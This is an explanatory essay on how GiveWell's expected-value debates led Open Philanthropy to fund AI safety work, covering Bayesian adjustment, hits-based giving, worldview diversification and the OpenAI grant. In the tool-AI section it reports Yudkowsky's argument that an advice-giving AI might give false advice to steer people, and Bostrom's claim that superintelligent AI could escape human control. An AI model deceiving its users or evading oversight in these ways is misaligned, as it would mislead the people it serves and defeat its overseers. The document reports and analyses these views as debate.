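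GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that when two actions have the same probability after you adjust for your doubts, you should still hesitate more over the one whose reasoning you trust less. This takes Karnofsky's caution further than the 2011 formula, which changes the estimate but still selects the action with the highest expected value.

### The prior does most of the work

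Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, agreed that extreme estimates should be adjusted toward a prior, but disagreed about the prior's shape. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, he wrote, you should expect a lower score on the next one. But a normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. Ord thought that the Green Revolution, which greatly raised crop yields, and the eradication of smallpox were too successful to fit either a normal or a log-normal prior.

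He also doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested the square root of X as one alternative. The adjusted value then becomes X/(1 + X), which rises towards 1 as X grows, so a bigger claim never counts for less. Karnofsky replied that for very rough estimates, the chance that the true value is no better than average should stay constant, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. That is plausible for a back-of-the-envelope guess, but less so for an estimate that someone has checked piece by piece.

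The researcher Carl Shulman showed that a normal prior fits the facts badly. Vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. Yet under a normal prior, the chance that a charity lies more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Someone who held that prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that the smallpox vaccine did as much good as it did.

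Shulman added a "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a long future, anyone who prevents its extinction does an immense amount of good. The prior rules out anyone doing that much good, so humanity must be doomed. Shulman thought it absurd to conclude this from an assumption about charities.

Karnofsky granted that a normal prior was unrealistic but said a log-normal one was defensible and would lead to the same broad conclusions. Steven Kaas disputed this in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) paid for his work and had an obvious interest in the answer, but readers can check the mathematics.

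Under a log-normal prior, the logarithm of a charity's value follows a bell curve. Kaas pointed out that the average value is then higher than the median, because a few very good charities raise it. To calculate the average, one adds half the variance to the mean of the logarithms before converting back. The table below applies this to a prior with a median of 1 and an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 2 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about seven.

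| Standard deviation of the prior, in logs | Estimate of 1,000 becomes | Estimate of 1,000,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | about 24 |
| 3 | about 480 | about 57,000 |

Both rows use the same estimate of 1,000 with the same error, so the change in the prior alone changes the answer by a factor of 80. Bigger claims also count for more in both rows. Karnofsky could reverse that by also letting the error in logs grow with the claim, but he would have to defend both that assumption and the prior.

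Kaas tried to find out how sceptical a donor would have to be about the value of humanity's future to prefer international aid to searching for asteroids. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the earth about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. Astronomers had spent roughly $100 million ruling out such an impact in the near future. By his rough sums, each $10,000 saved one living person and one ten-billionth of humanity's future. International aid was then thought to save a life for about $1,000. The asteroid search would match it if humanity's whole future was worth ten times as much as the lives of everyone alive.

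His case for AI risk research was weaker. It relied on Anna Salamon's estimate, given in a talk at the Singularity Summit, that such research saved eight lives per dollar. By that figure, aid would save more present lives per dollar only if the estimate had less than a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. Yudkowsky later listed the probabilities behind it: 80% that someone eventually builds advanced AI, 80% that it kills everyone without safeguards, 40% that people manage to put safeguards in place, and 30% that current work is the reason they do. They multiply to about 8%. Each is a guess, so the estimate is a good example of what Karnofsky was warning against.

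Karnofsky thought the key question was whether the chance of doing at least X units of good falls faster than X rises. If it does not, he said, Pascal's Mugging returns. Kaas replied with a prior that meets this condition. Under it, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Most of those million charities are not trying to do anything on that scale, so the odds are less hopeless than they sound for one that is. Ordinary evidence can also overcome such odds. If you meet a friend in a foreign city, you soon believe it, even though the odds against it beforehand may have been billions to one.

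### An argument that both sides rejected

Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the title of Kaas's post and always had. He said the adjustment rules out a charity only if it has no good case that its work will achieve anything and appeals instead to a tiny chance of an enormous result. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had discussed these questions with him, pointed out that global catastrophic risks were by then a priority for GiveWell Labs.

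Karnofsky also thought such appeals neglect what he called flow-through effects. A person whose life you save may go on to help others, with a small chance of a very large effect on the future. The astronomical stakes would then count in favor of ordinary aid too. Kaas had considered this and thought saving lives in poor countries was unlikely to also be the best way to make humanity safer.

Yudkowsky also rejected appeals to tiny probabilities. He wrote under the 2011 post that he kept telling his colleagues to stop making such appeals, and that people should not bother unless they could argue for a "medium probability of a large impact". He believed AI met this test because he thought smarter-than-human machines had a very large probability of an extremely large effect. Any single dollar would change the outcome only slightly, but Kaas noted that this is also true of political campaigns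 and medical research.

The Bayesian adjustment ruled out one bad argument for AI as a cause but did not settle whether the cause was good, since the two sides could still disagree about the probabilities. In 2011, Amodei disagreed with Yudkowsky more than Karnofsky's formula required. He wrote on GiveWell's blog that most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and relatively far off. He never expected to face a practical choice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that relieved poverty.

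### How much future is at stake

The philosopher David Thorstad has since questioned the other half of the calculation, the enormous value of preventing extinction. His 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* starts from the belief, common among people who work on existential risk, that the risk is high. If the risk stays high, humanity probably does not have long left, so surviving this century is worth less than it seems.

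If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on). Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. At a constant risk of 1%, it would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, and removing a tenth of this century's risk would add a tenth of a century.

This matters for Kaas's comparison, which needed the future to be worth ten times as much as everyone now alive. If the population stays steady and people live 70 years, four or five centuries are worth only about six or seven times as much, so the asteroid search narrowly loses to aid.

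The stakes become astronomical again if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing this century's risk adds about 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad argues there is little reason to expect such a steep and lasting fall. Someone could answer that settling other planets or building safe advanced AI would cause it, but they would then need evidence for that forecast as well as evidence that the charity works.

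## How Open Philanthropy came to fund AI work under a different standard

In 2010 GiveWell had no way to recommend work on extinction risks, even if Karnofsky had found the case for it convincing. It looked for charities that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable", as he put it in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account he posted in 2016. A group trying to make future AI safe could not offer such proof. In July 2010 a reader made this point in a comment on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky agreed and said he hoped GiveWell would broaden its work.

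GiveWell's staff began thinking about a less restricted project in February or March 2011. When the project opened that September as GiveWell Labs, they planned to spend a quarter of their research time on it, and donors had already promised it at least $1 million. Karnofsky wanted to remove two constraints. GiveWell had ruled out whole fields in advance, and it had to choose charities without knowing how much its readers would give them. The second constraint favoured charities that could use any amount of money and excluded projects that needed one funder to pay for everything.

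Karnofsky also wanted to attract richer donors. He observed in *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011) that GiveWell's influence came disproportionately from large gifts, and that people who gave more than $1 million a year usually wanted to fund whole projects. He did not mention AI in either announcement. In his plan for 2013, he guessed that the best opportunities lay outside GiveWell's traditional work.

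### The 2012 case against the Singularity Institute

GiveWell Labs could in principle have funded the Singularity Institute, and readers kept asking about it, so in 2012 Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend it. The institute's staff believed that someone would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people, and that it would pursue its goals at humanity's expense unless those goals matched human values. They hoped to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, whose goals would match those values.

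Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do this safely. Even if the institute designed such an AI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He reasoned that one small error could be fatal and that nobody could test the theory before relying on it.

Karnofsky thought that "tool" AI would be safer than an "agent". Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool shows a person the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. Since most software could work this way, he expected that advanced AI would too. He thought such tools could help researchers solve any remaining safety problems.

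He also found the institute's scenario too specific, because specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that theories written in 2012 would be useless. In a May 2011 exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, he told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, that some of its work resembled designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

His last complaint was that the institute had accomplished little. It had few endorsements from relevant experts and no major innovations, yet its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational. Two former employees had stolen $118,000, and he thought the institute had not properly explained what happened.

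Even so, Karnofsky called reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively promising cause and kept it on GiveWell Labs' agenda. He suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for later, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

### The replies, and what happened to tool AI

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded many of the complaints about its past competence. He said it had focused on building a movement because it lacked the money and people for serious technical research. He agreed that Friendly AI might be too hard, but thought that not trying would be worse.

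Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool would need the same safety expertise as an agent. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, scientists who could not check the prediction would have to trust it. If programmers instead told the system to choose advice that leads to good results, it might give false advice to get people to do what it had calculated was best. Yudkowsky thought that "just make suggestions", though easy to say in English, was hard to turn into a safe program.

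He also gave examples of software that acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, because human advice would be too slow or add too little. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

Leading AI systems now work as agents that write and run code and carry out long tasks without asking a person to approve each step, largely because constant approval would make them less useful. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were right about this pressure toward autonomy. Karnofsky's doubts about the institute's plan have held up better, since developers train today's systems on data and do not write out their goals in a form that anyone could prove safe.

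### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

The tool argument had appealed to Karnofsky partly because it seemed to explain why so few experts supported the institute. He assumed that any important subject had qualified experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. He guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments.

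Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed to have no specific reasons to dismiss the risks, and seemed either uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation. Open Philanthropy lists conversations in February and April with three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. By June, Karnofsky suspected that the field was neglecting a problem it could usefully work on.

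The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that year, arguing that an AI much more intelligent than people could escape their control and cause human extinction. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made the institute's case more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it drew a lot of favourable attention, and Russell, who had co-written a leading textbook on AI, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument.

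In early 2015 his team attended a conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. Reports from the conference convinced him that the experts had no strong hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

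This was good evidence against his old assumption, but weaker evidence that AI was dangerous. A lack of good objections supports an argument only if qualified people have looked for them, and Karnofsky had just concluded that few had. Open Philanthropy's reading of an open letter from the conference has the same weakness. Many AI researchers signed the letter, which called for work on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy reasoned that the problem of losing control of AI deserved more attention if the signers meant to support research on it, and that if they didn't, their failure to engage with it was also a reason for concern.

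Technical progress gave Karnofsky more direct reasons. In deep learning, a system learns from examples by adjusting a large network of simple calculations, and people often cannot tell how it reached an answer. This opacity weakened his hope that tools would be transparent. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and he came to think this might make agents easier to build than tools.

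He also became less insistent on feedback loops, in which people try something, see the result, correct it and try again. He had once thought ambitious projects were unlikely to succeed without them. One of GiveWell Labs' first projects was to examine 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many had come from a long-term plan with little feedback. He found more examples in his wider reading, such as Bell Labs, which had produced great value by taking long-term risks, and Jeremy Bentham, who, mostly by reasoning, had reached many moral conclusions that now look far-sighted.

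Histories of this kind suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember the visionaries who were right. Karnofsky doubted that the bias explained everything, since a handful of large foundations accounted for several of the successes. But he admitted he had not kept good records of his wider reading, so he could not say how often such plans failed.

Karnofsky also thought his changing social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and knew many people in effective altruism. People are poor judges of how much their friends influence them, but many of the other influences Karnofsky listed were public events, so that part of his account can be checked. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his change of view a major factor in Open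 Philanthropy's decision to work on AI.

### Hits-based giving

By 2016 Karnofsky had turned what he had learned from history into a policy, which Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving. It was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. At a New York event held by Open Philanthropy (2017), he compared this approach to venture capital, in which nine of ten big bets may fail "miserably and even comically" and the tenth makes up for them.

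Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation, which supported the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He thought rules that would have prevented such grants were wrong for this kind of giving, even if they were sensible elsewhere.

| | GiveWell | Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving |
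|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Uses trials and other measurements, and discounts weak ones | Does not require strong evidence, and may go against expert opinion |
| Who decides | Staff, with reviewers who did not investigate the grant | As few people as possible, ideally whoever knows the cause best |
| Public explanation | Publishes its calculations in detail | Gives its main reasons and doubts, but does not expect to convince everyone |
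| Failure | Requires a high likelihood of impact from top charities, but takes more risk elsewhere | Accepts that most grants may fail |

Each rule had a reason. Good evidence usually exists only where other funders have already paid for a lot of work, so requiring it would steer money away from neglected ideas. A large committee tends to reach defensible compromises instead of backing an unusual idea. If staff had to justify every grant to strangers, they might avoid the hardest ones to explain. In practice, Karnofsky and Tuna still had to approve each grant in 2016.

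GiveWell's bet on deworming was similar, except that researchers could test it with later surveys. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a grant has made human extinction less likely.

### Dividing money among worldviews

A funder that accepts long odds could end up spending everything on whichever cause might yield the most good. To avoid this, Open Philanthropy adopted worldview diversification, which it defined in 2016 as "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". A worldview is a set of assumptions about whose welfare matters and how best to improve it. Coefficient Giving still publishes the 2016 definition.

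Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews. One favours measurable improvements in people's health and wellbeing, often for the very poor. Another favours preventing global catastrophes, and a third favours scientific and technological progress. The fourth includes animals among those whose suffering counts.

A made-up example shows one argument for dividing the money. A funder has $200 million and gives worldview A a 60% chance of being right and worldview B a 40% chance. Whichever is right, the first $100 million spent on its preferred cause does 1,000 units of good and the next $100 million does 400. Money spent on the other cause does none. Spending everything on A's cause has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,400, or 840 units. Splitting the money evenly has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,000, or 1,000 units.

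The argument fails if B's benefits are 1,000 times larger, as some people believe is true of preventing extinction. Splitting the money then yields about 401,000 units, while spending it all on B yields 560,000. Coefficient Giving replies that the two worldviews may have no common unit, because they disagree about what kind of good matters. It acknowledges that this view is controversial and that splitting the money will not do the most good by any single standard. The policy keeps global health from losing all its money to AI, but it does not determine how large each share should be.

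### The AI grants and the separation

In 2015 Open Philanthropy decided to help fund a Future of Life Institute research programme. The institute had asked for proposals on keeping AI systems secure and under human control, and on AI's effects on law and the economy. Elon Musk had already given $10 million, and Karnofsky worried that the subject was no longer neglected. Karnofsky became more enthusiastic over the year, partly because he came to expect powerful AI sooner.

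The OpenAI grant was much more controversial. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for the laboratory, which was then a non-profit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, help oversee its safety work and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed society within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety.

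Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was mainly getting Open Philanthropy's approval in return for the seat. Karnofsky later said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done more harm than good.

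GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated less than three months after Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant, but they had planned the split for over a year. In a 2014 notice that Coefficient Giving keeps online, GiveWell had already described the project as becoming "something extremely different" from its work on evidence-backed charities. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that if the two groups had first met that year, they would not have chosen to merge. Some grant seekers had assumed that Open Philanthropy wanted GiveWell's kind of evidence, and he did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants to damage GiveWell's reputation. The new company could also make investments and support political work more easily than a charity could.

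GiveWell sold the project's assets for $2.65 million, and 15 employees moved with them. Board members without a conflict of interest approved the price. Much of Coefficient Giving's spending on global health and development has gone to organisations that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell says that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures pay no more than 20% of its operating costs, to limit its dependence on them.

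### Which arguments led to the split

The 2015 worm wars cannot have started this process, because they came four years after GiveWell Labs opened and at least a year after the AI inquiry began. They could have influenced later decisions, but neither organisation mentioned deworming when it explained the separation, nor did Karnofsky in his account of changing his mind.

The arguments about expected value fit the dates better. In August 2010 a reader asked Karnofsky whether any charity for people alive today could match even a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed "if taken literally", but said he knew of no project with more than a negligible effect on humanity's survival. He was also suspicious that the arguments sounded equally good whatever the facts were. Beckstead replied that small probabilities can be worth acting on. Voting can be reasonable, for example, even though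 a voter in some swing states has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election.

Karnofsky turned these doubts into the Bayesian adjustment a year later. One of his examples was DCP2's mistaken deworming estimate, so deworming entered the debate through a bad calculation rather than the Kenyan trial. But the expected-value debate explains his early resistance to AI better than it explains GiveWell Labs, which he justified by the limits on what GiveWell could fund. He began to study the Singularity Institute more seriously in 2011, partly because he was thinking about those limits and partly because more people were asking him whether to donate to it.

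### Objections to the new standard

Karnofsky had stated one of the best objections himself in 2010, when he wrote that projects with visible results in the short or medium term are "inherently more accountable". Hits-based giving makes it hard to tell good judgement from bad. If a funder makes ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about 35% of the time. If each has only a 5% chance, all ten will fail about 60% of the time. Ten failures are therefore only weak evidence that a funder chose badly, and with AI safety it may not even be clear which grants succeeded. AI has become as important as Karnofsky expected, which supports his choice of cause but does not show that his grants made AI safer.

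He replied that philanthropists can accept decades of waiting and frequent failure, which governments and companies usually cannot. He also wanted staff to seek out the best counterarguments and be open about their doubts. Coefficient Giving now adds that working across several worldviews helps it notice its blind spots and change direction when its views change.

Relying on a few people's judgement is riskier when they know the people they fund. Karnofsky accepted that Open Philanthropy might end up in an intellectual bubble. Its safeguards included disclosing relationships to whoever made the decision and consulting staff without such ties. But he refused to exclude his friends' advice, because a few grants might do most of Open Philanthropy's good, and his friends might be the ones to suggest them. This reasoning does not make their advice easier for outsiders to check. In August 2017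 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded, so outsiders no longer got the kind of information it had published about OpenAI months earlier.

Funding the effective altruism movement is also somewhat circular. Karnofsky trusted the movement more because Open Philanthropy's research had come to favour several of the movement's preferred causes, but many of the researchers belonged to the movement. He then supported grants to help it grow, which would produce more people likely to share Open Philanthropy's views. He defended this by saying that few others had thought as long about such unusual questions, and that he also valued criticism from people who rejected the movement's basic aim.

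Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's explanations, unlike GiveWell's, would not always be enough to convince a sceptical reader. The explanations were mainly for large donors who had time to investigate further, and he thought people with little time could reasonably keep giving to GiveWell's top charities.
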